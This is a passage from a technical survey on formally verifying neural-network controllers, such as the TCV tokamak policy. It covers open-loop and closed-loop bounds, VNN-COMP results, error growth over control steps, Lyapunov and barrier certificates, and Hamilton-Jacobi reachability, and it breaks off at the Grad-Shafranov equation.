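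ELU would be easy to add. Its graph curves upward, so any tangent lies below it and a straight line between two of its points lies above it. On an interval [a, b] with a negative and b positive,

eᵖ − 1 + eᵖ(x − p) ≤ ELU(x) ≤ eᵃ − 1 + (b − eᵃ + 1)(x − a)/(b − a),

for any p ≤ 0. A tool could tune p in the same way that CROWN's successors tune the slope for ReLU.

LayerNorm is harder to handle because each of its outputs depends on all 256 neurons and involves a division. A tool could break it into sums, squares, a square root and a quotient, but bounding these separately would lose the dependence between them. The bounds become very loose if the standard deviation might be close to zero anywhere in the input set. The standard deviation should barely change over a narrow range of measurements, which would make LayerNorm almost linear there.

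The tanh that follows LayerNorm confines the first layer's outputs to between −1 and 1, whatever the sensors read. Simple interval arithmetic on the remaining layers then gives a finite limit on every voltage command. This limit would probably be far too wide to support any useful conclusion about the plasma.

### What could be proved now?

With bounds for ELU and LayerNorm in place, verifying open-loop properties looks feasible. For a chosen moment in a discharge, a tool could let the 92 measurements vary within a noise range and prove that every voltage command stays within set limits. It could also prove that the vertical-control coil always pushes a displaced plasma back towards its target, or bound how much one faulty probe can change the commands. A full discharge would require 10,000 such checks, one for each set of targets. The checks are independent, so graphics processors could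 run many in parallel.

These checks could split the input set only a little, because halving the range of each of the 92 measurements would produce about 5 × 10²⁷ boxes. A tool could instead vary only a few physical quantities, such as the plasma's height and current, and calculate the measurements from the linear model. Splitting those few dimensions would be practical, but allowing for independent noise in each measurement would add 92 more.

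Closed-loop proofs over a few steps may also be possible with a linear plasma model. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) shows how such a proof could work. For a linear plant and a tanh network z, it bounds

c · (Ax + Bz(x) + d)

over all the current states x, where c is a direction in the state space. Repeating this for several directions gives a polyhedron that contains every possible next state, and the method then starts again from that polyhedron. The example is a quadrotor model with six state variables and a network of two 32-neuron layers, which has about 1,400 parameters. A linear TCV model would have about 17 times as many state variables, and the policy has about 190 times as many parameters.

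The spacecraft-docking benchmark has a linear plant and a network as wide as the TCV policy's, with half as many hidden layers. CORA failed to verify it, but JuliaReach succeeded with a narrower initial set. So a proof covering a few dozen steps of a linear plasma model is plausible if the initial set is narrow enough. This remains a conjecture, because the docking plant has only four state variables and its policy observes all of them.

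### Has anyone tried?

Degrave and colleagues named robustness as a topic for future work and suggested analyzing the nonlinear dynamics. Nobody appears to have published a formal verification of the policy. Tracey and colleagues worked on its accuracy and training time instead. They reduced shape errors by up to 65 per cent in simulation and tested improved policies on TCV.

More recent studies of other tokamak policies test robustness in simulation. Xing and colleagues compared their learned controller for EXL-50U with two conventional ones under measurement errors and limits on the coils' power supply. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a policy for a simulated reactor-scale plasma. The policy has seven inputs and adjusts the plasma current, heating power and elongation twice a second. They added a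 false offset to one measurement, and in separate tests they replaced the model of heat transport and changed several plasma conditions without retraining the policy. It continued to respond appropriately. But each test case was a single simulated run and the policy came from a single training run, so the results give no guarantee for untested conditions.

Degrave and colleagues state that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. They recommend a separate protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an automatic shutdown, for a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* cites machine protection as a concern about reinforcement learning, which helps explain why its design keeps classical controllers between the network and the coils.

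## Why can much larger networks be verified outside the loop than inside it?

Open-loop tools have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 6,000 times as many as the largest network with a complete proof in the 2026 closed-loop competition. Most open-loop proofs cover one pass through a network from a very small set of inputs. A closed-loop tool has to send a wider set through both the network and the plant many times, and the errors from each pass carry into the next.

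### What open-loop tools have proved

VNN-COMP is the annual competition for open-loop verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes thirteen tools and 3,373 regular-track problems, called instances. Each instance has a network, a set of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit, usually between 20 seconds and 20 minutes.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances (94 per cent), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck settled 3,108, PyRAT 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. CORA, the fastest tool on the closed-loop quadrotor, settled only 1,776, partly because it entered about half of the benchmarks.

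*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), lists 12 benchmarks in the regular track. The track had 24 in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances, including 1,493 proofs. These totals are a poor measure of progress because the benchmarks changed. The largest network in both 2024 and 2025 was VGG-16, an image classifier.

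The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Set of inputs | Proved | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to between one and all pixels of an image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | small changes to one image | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
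| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | changes of up to 1/255 per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 203,000 | 4 | regions of the state space | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | the whole square from −2 to 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |

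One benchmark has even more inputs than VGG-16, about 1.2 million, but the tools found counterexamples for all six of its instances, so it contributed no proofs.

By a rough count, three-fifths of α,β-CROWN's proofs establish that a classifier gives the right label throughout a small neighbourhood of one input. These neighbourhoods can be extremely small. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. With neighbourhoods of that size, covering one metre of movement along a line would take 50,000 proofs, and covering 90 degrees of rotation as well would take about nine billion.

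The benchmarks with thousands of inputs have tiny input sets, and only those with few inputs have wide ones. A closed-loop problem falls between these extremes. The quadrotor, for example, has twelve state variables, six of which can start anywhere in a range 0.8 wide.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify in open loop. The vision transformers are smaller than the TCV policy, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances undecided. Their designers had simplified them by replacing layer normalization, which the TCV policy uses, with an operation that is linear once training ends. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had removed the instances with known counterexamples, so this benchmark would not reveal a tool that wrongly reports proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

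The taxiing benchmark is more encouraging for control. Its network combines an image generator with a camera-based controller, and has about ten times as many parameters as the largest network with a complete closed-loop proof. The task is to show that the network's output stays close to a simple linear formula throughout a region of states. Nine tools settled all 60 instances. Open-loop tools can therefore handle a controller of this size even over regions of states, provided that only a few quantities vary.

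### The loop uses the network at every step

A closed-loop proof over 50 control steps involves 50 copies of the network, each receiving a state that depends on the previous copy's output. The quadrotor's policy has three hidden layers, so the proof has to cover 150 hidden layers. By comparison, the larger CIFAR-100 classifier has 21 layers. A one-second run on TCV would involve 40,000 hidden layers.

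Verification inside the loop is difficult mainly because the tool has to approximate so many nonlinear functions in sequence. A loose bound on one layer widens the range of inputs to the next, so the tool has to use looser bounds there too. The amount of arithmetic is a smaller problem. Fifty passes through the quadrotor's policy take fewer than half a million multiplications, compared with about 15 billion for a single pass through VGG-16.

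A narrow input set largely avoids this. If a ReLU neuron's input stays positive throughout the set, the neuron acts as a linear function and adds no error, and if its input stays negative, the neuron outputs zero. Many neurons' inputs keep the same sign under a tiny change to an image, but more of them tend to change sign across a wider set of states.

### The plant is harder to bound than a ReLU

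A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a tool can split its input range there and represent both pieces exactly. The sines, cosines and products in a plant's equations are curved, so no finite number of splits makes them linear.

For a function that curves in one direction, with a second derivative of at most M, two parallel lines can enclose the graph over an interval of width w with a gap of at most

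Mw²/8.

Halving the interval cuts this gap to a quarter, but repeated halving never removes it. Products behave similarly. Over a box with sides w₁ and w₂, the closest pair of parallel planes enclosing the graph of xy has a gap of w₁w₂/2.

The best open-loop tools can handle such functions. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the networks include sines, cosines and squares to model power flow in a grid. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40. But each instance needs only one pass through the physics, and its inputs vary around a known solution. In a closed loop, the plant's nonlinearity adds error at every step. Akinwande and colleagues found that it accounted for most of the error on the competition's controllers.

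### The loop feeds the error back

An open-loop tool can stop once it has bounded the network's output, while a closed-loop tool has to start each step from the bounds it computed in the previous one, including their excess width. A simple recursion shows when this excess becomes a problem.

Let w(k) be the width of the enclosure after k steps. During one step, the tool's calculation multiplies the existing width by a factor L and adds a fixed amount e for disturbances, rounding and approximation error:

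w(k+1) = L w(k) + e.

If L is not 1, there is one width that the recursion leaves unchanged, w* = e/(1 − L). Subtracting w* from both sides gives

w(k+1) − w* = L (w(k) − w*).

The distance from w* is therefore multiplied by L at every step, and

w(k) = Lᵏ w(0) + e (Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1).

If L = 1, the width is w(0) + ke. The table shows the results for e = 0.0001 when the starting state is known exactly, so w(0) = 0.

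| Control steps | L = 1.01 | L = 1 | L = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0064 | 0.005 | 0.0040 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁴¹ | 1 | 0.01 |

After 50 steps the three widths are similar, and all might be small enough for a proof. After 10,000 steps the enclosure with L = 1.01 is too wide to be useful, while the one with L = 0.99 has levelled off at a width of 0.01. A value of L slightly above 1 has little effect over 50 steps, so success on a 50-step benchmark is weak evidence that a tool could handle the 10,000 steps of a TCV run.

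A long horizon prevents verification only if the tool's enclosure fails to capture the stabilising effect of the feedback. If L is below 1, the tool may not need to compute every step. If the plant and policy do not change with time, and the enclosure at some step lies entirely inside an earlier one, all later states must stay within the enclosures already computed. The tool cannot apply this shortcut directly to a whole TCV discharge because the targets change, but it could apply it while they stay constant.

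L depends on the tool as well as the loop. In the one-dimensional example of a stable loop, L was 1.7 with plain intervals and 0.7 with the best linear bounds. L also depends on the shape of the enclosure. For example, a loop with two state variables might rotate the state by 45 degrees and shrink it by a tenth in each step. A zonotope can rotate with the state, which gives L = 0.9, but with a box the wrapping effect raises L to 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27.

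Some loops have no contraction for the analysis to capture. For example, the quadrotor's specification ignores sideways drift, and if the policy did not correct this drift, L would be 1 or above in that direction. An enclosure of the sideways position would then keep widening, but this would matter only if it affected the altitude.

The recursion is optimistic in treating e as constant. Curved functions add an error proportional to the square of the width, as in the formula Mw²/8. Suppose L = 0.99 and

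e = 0.0001 + 0.1w².

An enclosure that starts with a width of 0.08 now shrinks to about 0.011, but one that starts at 0.10 in the same loop grows without limit. The threshold is a starting width of about 0.089. Something similar probably happened in the closed-loop competition, where JuliaReach verified the quadrotor and CORA verified the cart and pole only after their developers had shrunk the initial sets.

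### Splitting gets expensive quickly

A tool can bring a wide set below such a threshold by cutting it into smaller pieces. Dividing each of d variables into n parts gives nᵈ pieces to analyse. Ten parts per variable reduce the error from curvature by a factor of about a hundred, but this takes 10,000 pieces with four variables and a trillion with twelve. At a million pieces per second, a single control step would take a hundredth of a second with four variables and more than 11 days with twelve.

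Cai, Fan and Bak's analysis of the camera-based braking system divided two variables into 100 intervals each, giving 10,000 cells. A grid of the same resolution for a quadrotor with twelve state variables would have 10²⁴ cells.

Splitting again at later steps can produce even more pieces. If a tool halved every piece once per step and never merged any, it would have about 10¹⁵ pieces after 50 steps. Tools therefore split selectively, and they often merge many small enclosures into one larger one, which brings back some of the error that splitting removed.

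Selective splitting works very well for networks with few inputs. VNN-COMP includes a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties in the ACAS Xu benchmark. α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, proved all 139, often in about two seconds each. When researchers first studied these properties, some took days and others remained unsolved.

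For an image with 150,528 inputs, dividing the input set is infeasible, since cutting every input range in half would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ pieces. Open-loop tools split neurons instead. This can also produce exponentially many cases, but a small input set leaves fewer neurons to split. In a closed loop, splitting neurons would not remove the error from the plant.

### What complexity theory says about the worst case

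In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who developed the early verification tool Reluplex, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given linear property. This means a proposed violation is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and one that did could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

Checking is easy because, once someone specifies which neurons are active, the network becomes linear and the problem reduces to solving linear inequalities. To show that finding a violation is hard, one can build a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where each clause contains three variables or their negations. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or not b or c", a neuron computes

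ReLU(b − a − c),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these values, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output that detects them. For each variable x, it adds

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 is then a solution to the puzzle. One hidden layer is enough, with one neuron per clause and two per variable.

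A VNN-COMP benchmark called SAT ReLU uses a construction of this size, with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled all 100 instances. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, so it does not imply that a given controller will be hard to verify.

Closed-loop verification includes open-loop verification as a special case, so it is at least as hard. If the plant is piecewise linear and the number of steps is fixed, the whole loop is equivalent to a larger ReLU network, and the problem is still NP-complete. If the plant has polynomial equations in discrete time, the problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Algorithms can decide this for every such system, but they take exponential time in the worst case. That result doesn't cover plants with sines or continuous-time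 dynamics. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can settle every case when the number of steps is unlimited.

Worst-case theory does little to explain the gap in scale, because it puts open-loop problems and piecewise-linear closed loops of fixed length in the same complexity class. The width of the sets, the plant's curvature and the accumulation of error explain the gap better.

### Can unrolling the loop remove the difference?

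A loop with a fixed number of steps is arguably just a deep network. A tool could write out the whole loop as one computation, as CLIPPER does, and benefit from the techniques that make α,β-CROWN successful. The specification format is no longer an obstacle, because the version introduced in 2026 supports nonlinear operations and several networks in one problem, according to the VNN-COMP 2026 report.

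Unrolling helps because the tool does not have to enclose the state in a new box after every step. In the rotating loop above, the box grows by a factor of 1.27 per step if the tool analyses each step separately. Two steps together turn the state by 90 degrees and shrink it to 81 per cent of its size. A square turned by 90 degrees is still aligned with the axes, so analysing two steps at a time is enough to keep the box shrinking over any horizon.

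The braking system provides some evidence from a much larger network. According to Akinwande and colleagues, Cai, Fan and Bak's method proved more cells safe as it unrolled more steps, apparently none with one step at a time, 384 with two and 2,669 with three. But Cai, Fan and Bak could unroll no more than three steps, because the combined network grew with each one. CLIPPER later unrolled more of the loop, but its analysis of the network added only 11 cells to those that drag alone made safe.

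Computing time also grows faster than the number of steps. To get the tightest linear bounds, a tool works backward from each step to the initial set. This takes one pass for the first step, two for the second, and so on, so a loop of T steps needs T(T + 1)/2 single-step passes. A 50-step loop needs 1,275 passes and a 10,000-step loop needs about 50 million.

CLIPPER reduces this work by using the boxes from a first, step-by-step pass to choose its linear bounds, which must hold throughout each box. If the boxes grow too large during the first pass, the bounds for later steps become very loose, and combining them cannot recover all the lost precision. CLIPPER can split the boxes and try again, but splitting requires more computation. It did not solve the 50-step quadrotor problem, although the policy has only 192 hidden neurons.

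Unrolling can therefore make closed-loop proofs possible for larger networks, especially when the plant is simple and a few steps are enough to show contraction. But these proofs still lack the tiny input sets that make many of the largest open-loop proofs possible. For a controller like TCV's, a more promising approach would be to unroll short blocks of steps and show that the enclosure is no wider at the end of each block than at the beginning. Adding more blocks would then increase the computing time but not the enclosure's width.

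## Can a stability certificate replace step-by-step reachability?

A stability certificate can replace step-by-step reachability for small systems that must settle at a fixed operating point, especially when researchers train the policy and the certificate together. One check covers all future time, but it must cover a whole region of states, and the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. The largest certificates described here for control loops with a neural policy cover eight variables, while reachability tools have verified a quadrotor with twelve.

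### One inequality for all future time

The usual certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number, much like an energy. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If f(x, policy(x)) is the state one control step after x, the main condition is

V(f(x, policy(x))) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x), for a fixed κ between 0 and 1.

V therefore loses at least a fraction κ of its value at every step, so after any number of steps k, however large, it is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where x(k+1) = 0.7x(k), the function V(x) = x² satisfies the condition with κ = 0.51, because 0.7² = 0.49.

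The rate κ also shows whether a loop meets a deadline. The cart and pole must achieve a hundredfold reduction within 400 steps. A quadratic V would have to shrink by a factor of 10,000 in that time, which would require a κ of at least 2.3 per cent.

The argument applies the inequality again at each new state, so every new state has to lie in the region where the tool checked the inequality. Suppose the tool checked the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1, using V = x² + 100y². If the loop moves the state from (0, 1) to (5, 0), V falls from 100 to 25 and the inequality holds. But the tool did not check the inequality at (5, 0), which is outside the square, so V might rise on the next step.

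To rule this out, the proof uses a sublevel set, S = {x in B : V(x) < ρ}, where B is a box around the target. If every step from S ends inside B, then every step also ends inside S, because V decreases at each step. S is then *invariant*: no trajectory can leave it, and every trajectory that starts in S converges to the target.

Verification tools work on boxes, so Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, turned this into a condition on every x in B:

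V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(f(x, policy(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and f(x, policy(x)) is in B.

Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box B, then kept only the largest sublevel set of V that fit inside it. For a loop that shrinks every state by a tenth per step, with V as the sum of squares, they would certify only the largest ball inside the box, although the whole box is invariant. The ball fills 79 per cent of the box in two dimensions but only 0.03 per cent in twelve.

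In continuous time, V must decrease along the direction of motion, so the condition becomes ∇V(x) · f(x, policy(x)) ≤ −κV(x). Where S touches the edge of the box, the motion must not point out of the box.

A *barrier function* h proves safety without requiring convergence. It is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and it has to satisfy

∇h(x) · f(x, policy(x)) ≥ −αh(x), for some α > 0.

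So h can fall, but the maximum rate at which it can do so shrinks as it approaches zero. It stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt) and never becomes negative. The tutorial on α,β-CROWN by Li and colleagues also describes control barrier functions, which require only that some permitted command satisfy the inequality. Verifying one proves that a safe command exists, but not that a particular policy will issue it.

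### Training the policy and certificate together

There is no general recipe for finding V. Yang and colleagues train it together with the policy, using forms that satisfy some of the conditions automatically:

policy(x) = clamp(N(x) − N(x*) + u*) and V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*).

Here x* is the target, u* is the command that holds the system there, N is a neural network, and clamp limits the command to the permitted range. The policy always outputs u* at the target, and V is always positive elsewhere. For some systems, V also includes a neural network, which allows more complicated shapes than this quadratic form.

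Training alternates between using gradients to search for states that violate the decrease condition and adjusting the policy and V to remove the violations. The loss function also rewards a larger S and penalises large weights, which make the network harder to bound. When the search stops finding violations, α,β-CROWN tries to prove by branch and bound that B contains none. Repeating the proof with different values of ρ finds the largest S that α,β-CROWN can certify.

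The method also works when the policy cannot observe the whole state. An observer predicts the next state with the plant model, and a second network corrects the prediction using the difference between actual and expected measurements. V must then cover both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. Yang and colleagues produced the first formal certificates for neural policies that observe only part of the state. One controls a pendulum using only its angle, and another controls a quadrotor in a vertical plane using lidar. The proofs allow the initial estimate to be wrong but assume the sensors have no noise.

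Removing individual violations can still leave a policy hard to verify if the verifier's bounds are loose. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains on the bounds themselves. Its algorithm divides B into pieces, adjusts the policy and V to improve the bound on each piece, and splits the pieces that still fail. The final proof, which starts from these pieces, took 0.8 hours for the lidar quadrotor, while a proof that started from undivided B had not finished after 12 hours.

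The new method reduced the total time, including training, from 9 hours to 2.8 for the lidar quadrotor. For a planar quadrotor whose policy observes the full state, the total rose from 1.2 hours to 1.5, but the certified region was 16 times larger.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, aimed for larger regions in continuous time. They train V to resemble a Zubov function, which is zero at the target and approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. This region is the full set of states from which the loop converges. Their algorithm samples states inside and outside its current estimate of the region, and enlarges the training box to include trajectories that move away before returning. A second stage removes violations. On the cart and pole, α,β-CROWN verified the policy trained with both stages, but not the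 result of either stage alone.

### Which systems have certificates?

The table combines results from three groups. Shi and colleagues certified the discrete-time systems, and Li and colleagues (2025) covered the continuous-time cart and pole. The robot arm and the epidemic model come from Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*. "Variables" includes estimation errors, and "further pieces" counts the boxes that α,β-CROWN examined after training. A dash marks a missing figure.

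| System | Variables | Neurons per hidden layer of the policy | Verification time | Further pieces | Certified volume | Share of box B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8 | 1.8 s | 12 | 505 | 88% |
| Path-following vehicle | 2 | 8 | 3.0 s | 60,000 | 20.8 | 58% |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 8 | 5.3 s | 134,000 | 12.2 | 52% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 8 | 2.7 s | 18,000 | 1.35 | 8% |
| Planar vertical-take-off aircraft | 6 | 8 | 16 s | 41 million | 47 | 0.9% |
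| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8 | 49 s | 154 million | 54 | 1.0% |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8 | 0.8 h | 2.7 billion | 0.0000011 | 0.1% |
| Cart and pole, continuous time | 4 | – | 21 h | – | 306 | – |
| Two-link robot arm, continuous time | 4 | 64 | 143 s | – | – | – |
| Epidemic model, continuous time | 10 | no policy | 3 s | – | – | – |

The volumes mix units such as metres and radians, so they can be compared only between versions of the same system. The shares depend on the choice of box, but they still show how hard the larger systems are. Shi and colleagues set a training target of 10 per cent for the cart and pole and all the systems with six or eight variables. They came close on the cart and pole but fell far short on the others.

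Most of these policies are tiny. In Yang and colleagues' version, the planar quadrotor's policy has two layers of eight neurons, or 146 parameters. The competition's quadrotor policy has 64 times as many parameters, and the TCV policy about 1,800 times as many.

The lidar quadrotor has the most variables of any system in the table with a neural policy, but only four of its eight variables describe the aircraft, and the rest are estimation errors. A quadratic V, a narrow box and a discrete-time model also make the proof easier. In continuous time, the tool has to bound the gradient of V multiplied by the plant equations, and linear functions approximate products poorly. This helps explain why the continuous-time cart and pole took 21 hours, although its certified region is also more than 200 times as large.

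The epidemic model has ten variables, each giving the level of infection in one part of a network. It is easier to certify because it has no policy, its equations contain only products of two variables, and the infection dies out by itself. Yarbrough and colleagues use a small ReLU network for V, which divides the state space into 107 regions. V is linear in each region, so its gradient is a constant vector c and the condition reduces to

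c · f(x) < 0.

Only the plant is still nonlinear, and their tool, Hyperlyve, can check the regions in parallel. When α,β-CROWN analysed V and the plant together over the whole domain, it did not finish within an hour on any version of the epidemic model with seven or more variables.

Hyperlyve's tests check only that V is positive and decreasing, not that trajectories stay in the box, although Yarbrough and colleagues describe the whole box as certified. A robot arm that is at the edge of its permitted range of angles and moving outwards leaves the box immediately. For the arm, the tests therefore guarantee convergence only from sublevel sets of V that fit inside the box.

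The time model also limits all the results for neural policies. The discrete-time proofs approximate the plant equations with time steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds, while the continuous-time proofs assume that the policy updates its command continuously. Neither kind of proof covers sample-and-hold control of a continuous plant, which several reachability tools can handle.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

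Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a safety function from the plant equations, so there is no need to guess its form. Let l(x) be positive for safe states and zero or negative for failures, such as collisions. The value function J(x, t) is the lowest value of l that the worst possible disturbance can cause between time t and the end of the horizon T. It solves

min{∂J/∂t + H, l(x) − J} = 0, with J(x, T) = l(x),

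where H is the smallest value of ∇J · f that a disturbance can produce. A solver starts from J = l at the end of the horizon and works backward. The loop is safe from every state where J is positive at the starting time.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) extended the method to policies that act on uncertain state estimates. They combine the policy, sensors and estimator with the plant, then treat the estimation error as another disturbance. The exact worst case can be hard to find for a neural policy, so they use a verification tool to bound the commands the policy could issue for any error in the permitted range. Minimising over all these commands makes H too low, which can make safe states look unsafe but never the reverse.

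They applied the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi and to a rover with a neural policy. The aircraft model has three state variables. The analysis replaces the camera and its image-processing network with a bound on their combined error, so the guarantee holds only if the real errors stay within that bound.

These guarantees are deterministic for the exact value function, but solvers usually approximate J on a grid, so a strict proof also has to bound the numerical error. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables.

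A neural network can approximate J without a grid. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network to satisfy the equation at sampled states, and they used it on a nine-variable problem with three vehicles. But small errors at those samples do not prove that J is correct in between. Lin and Bansal later added probabilistic guarantees based on random simulations. In the simplest case, if N randomly chosen starting states all prove safe, then with confidence 1 − β the unsafe fraction is at most

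ln(1/β)/N.

Ten thousand safe runs put the unsafe fraction below 0.1 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence, regardless of the number of state variables. However, the machine could visit the unsafe states often. *SCORE* (2026) uses another statistical method, extreme value theory, to certify regions of attraction.

Li and colleagues' two-stage work shows how much easier sampling is than proof. They trained a policy for a quadrotor with twelve state variables, and more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. By the formula above, the fraction of starting states that fail is below three in a million with 95 per cent confidence. But a gradient search often found states where V increased, so V was not a valid certificate. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, they proved in 58 hours that trajectories cannot leave a certain sublevel set, but they did not prove that the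 trajectories converge.

### The cost of covering a region

As with reachability, splitting takes far more computation when there are many state variables. A newer feature of α,β-CROWN removes parts of a piece that cannot contain a violation. Its developers say in Kaulen and colleagues' competition report that this can reduce the time for Lyapunov problems by more than half. But cutting every piece in two along a single variable would double the number of pieces and roughly cancel that reduction.

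States near the target are also difficult to verify. With a quadratic V, the required decrease at distance r from the target is proportional to r², and the error of linear bounds on a piece of width w is roughly proportional to w². The pieces therefore have to shrink in proportion to r, and each halving of the distance requires about as many new pieces as the last. Because this splitting never reaches the target, many proofs leave out a small neighbourhood around it. Hyperlyve excludes states within 0.000001 of the target in every variable.

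Part of the decline in certified volume comes from geometry. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei and Khorrami (2026) tested a ring of coupled variables. The invariant region filled 87 per cent of the box with two variables, 30 per cent with four, 6 per cent with six and 0.85 per cent with eight. The largest ball that fits inside the box would fill 79, 31, 8 and 1.6 per cent of it in the same dimensions. A small share therefore leaves much of the box without a guarantee, but it does not necessarily mean that the verifier failed.

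Reachability can avoid some of this difficulty by starting from a narrow set. In the competition's quadrotor proof, six of the twelve variables start at exactly zero. A certificate would have to cover a full region around the target, including tilted and spinning states. A combined method could use reachability until the computed enclosure of the quadrotor's states fits inside a small invariant set, then use a certificate for that set to cover all later time.

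### Policies that already exist

Training a policy for its certificate is of little use to someone who wants to keep a working policy unchanged. Hyperlyve keeps the policy fixed and trains only V. The robot arm's policy has four layers of 64 neurons, or about 12,900 parameters, and finding and proving a certificate took 53 minutes. So a network larger than the competition quadrotor's policy can be certified when the plant has only four state variables.

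Even small systems can be hard for general-purpose solvers. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used one such solver, dReal, to certify a neural policy for a system with three state variables, in which an iron ball is held at a set height. But dReal returned no result for the two-stage method's cart and pole.

An ordinary policy may not have a certificate. If its output at the target differs slightly from the command needed to stay there, the loop settles somewhere else or keeps moving. Li and colleagues (2025) found this mistake in two earlier methods, which made their convergence guarantees unsound. Even for a stable loop, training may fail to find a valid V, and that failure does not show whether the policy is safe.

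Errors in the verification code can also invalidate a certificate. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier proof for the planar vertical-take-off aircraft had not checked part of the box. The code was supposed to exclude only states in which all six variables were within 0.1 of zero, but it excluded any state in which even one was. For a box from −1 to 1 in each variable, this error leaves 47 per cent of the volume unchecked. After the earlier method's developers corrected the code, their training no longer succeeded on this system.

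For the TCV controller, V would have to depend on all of the about 100 variables in the full plasma model, because the measurements alone do not determine what happens next. Splitting a region with that many variables would be infeasible.

### Moving targets

A standard Lyapunov function proves convergence to one fixed state, but the TCV policy follows targets that change during the discharge. One option is to treat a small change in the target as a disturbance. Li and colleagues' tutorial gives a suitable condition, which allows a disturbance to add up to ν to V at each step:

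V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν.

If V(x) is at most ρ and ν is at most κρ, the right-hand side is also at most ρ, so the state stays within the sublevel set. A slowly moving target could satisfy this condition, but the certificate would guarantee only that the plasma stays near the target, not that it reaches it.

Contraction is a stronger property, in which any two trajectories move closer together. The tutorial's version measures the distance between nearby states with a matrix M(x) and requires that distance to shrink by a fixed factor at every step. If the desired motion is a possible trajectory of the loop, all other trajectories in the certified region converge to it. But the tool must check pairs of states, which doubles the number of variables to 24 for a quadrotor and about 200 for the TCV model. Because the targets are also inputs to the TCV policy, the proof would have to hold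 for each set of targets, including those that switch the plasma between limited and diverted shapes.

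## What can be proved when the plant has no simple equations?

When the plant has no simple equations, a proof can still cover a simplified model together with a bound on its error. The proof applies to the real machine only while the error stays within the bound. In practice the bound usually comes from data, so it is either an untested assumption outside the recorded cases or a statistical statement. Nobody appears to have established such a bound for the TCV plasma.

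Reachability tools need an explicit function f(x, u) built from operations they can enclose, such as sums, products and sines. A physical experiment provides only recordings of the commands and the measurements that followed at a finite number of instants. These measurements usually omit part of the state. A simulator can start from any state, including ones too dangerous to try on the machine, but it computes one trajectory at a time.

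### The plasma simulator as an object of proof

FGE, the simulator used to train the TCV policy, has no short formula for the next state because at every time step it searches for a plasma in which the magnetic forces balance the pressure. Heiß and colleagues write this condition, the Grad-Shafranov equation, as

Δ*ψ = −4π²(μ₀R²p′(ψ) + T(ψ)T′(ψ)).

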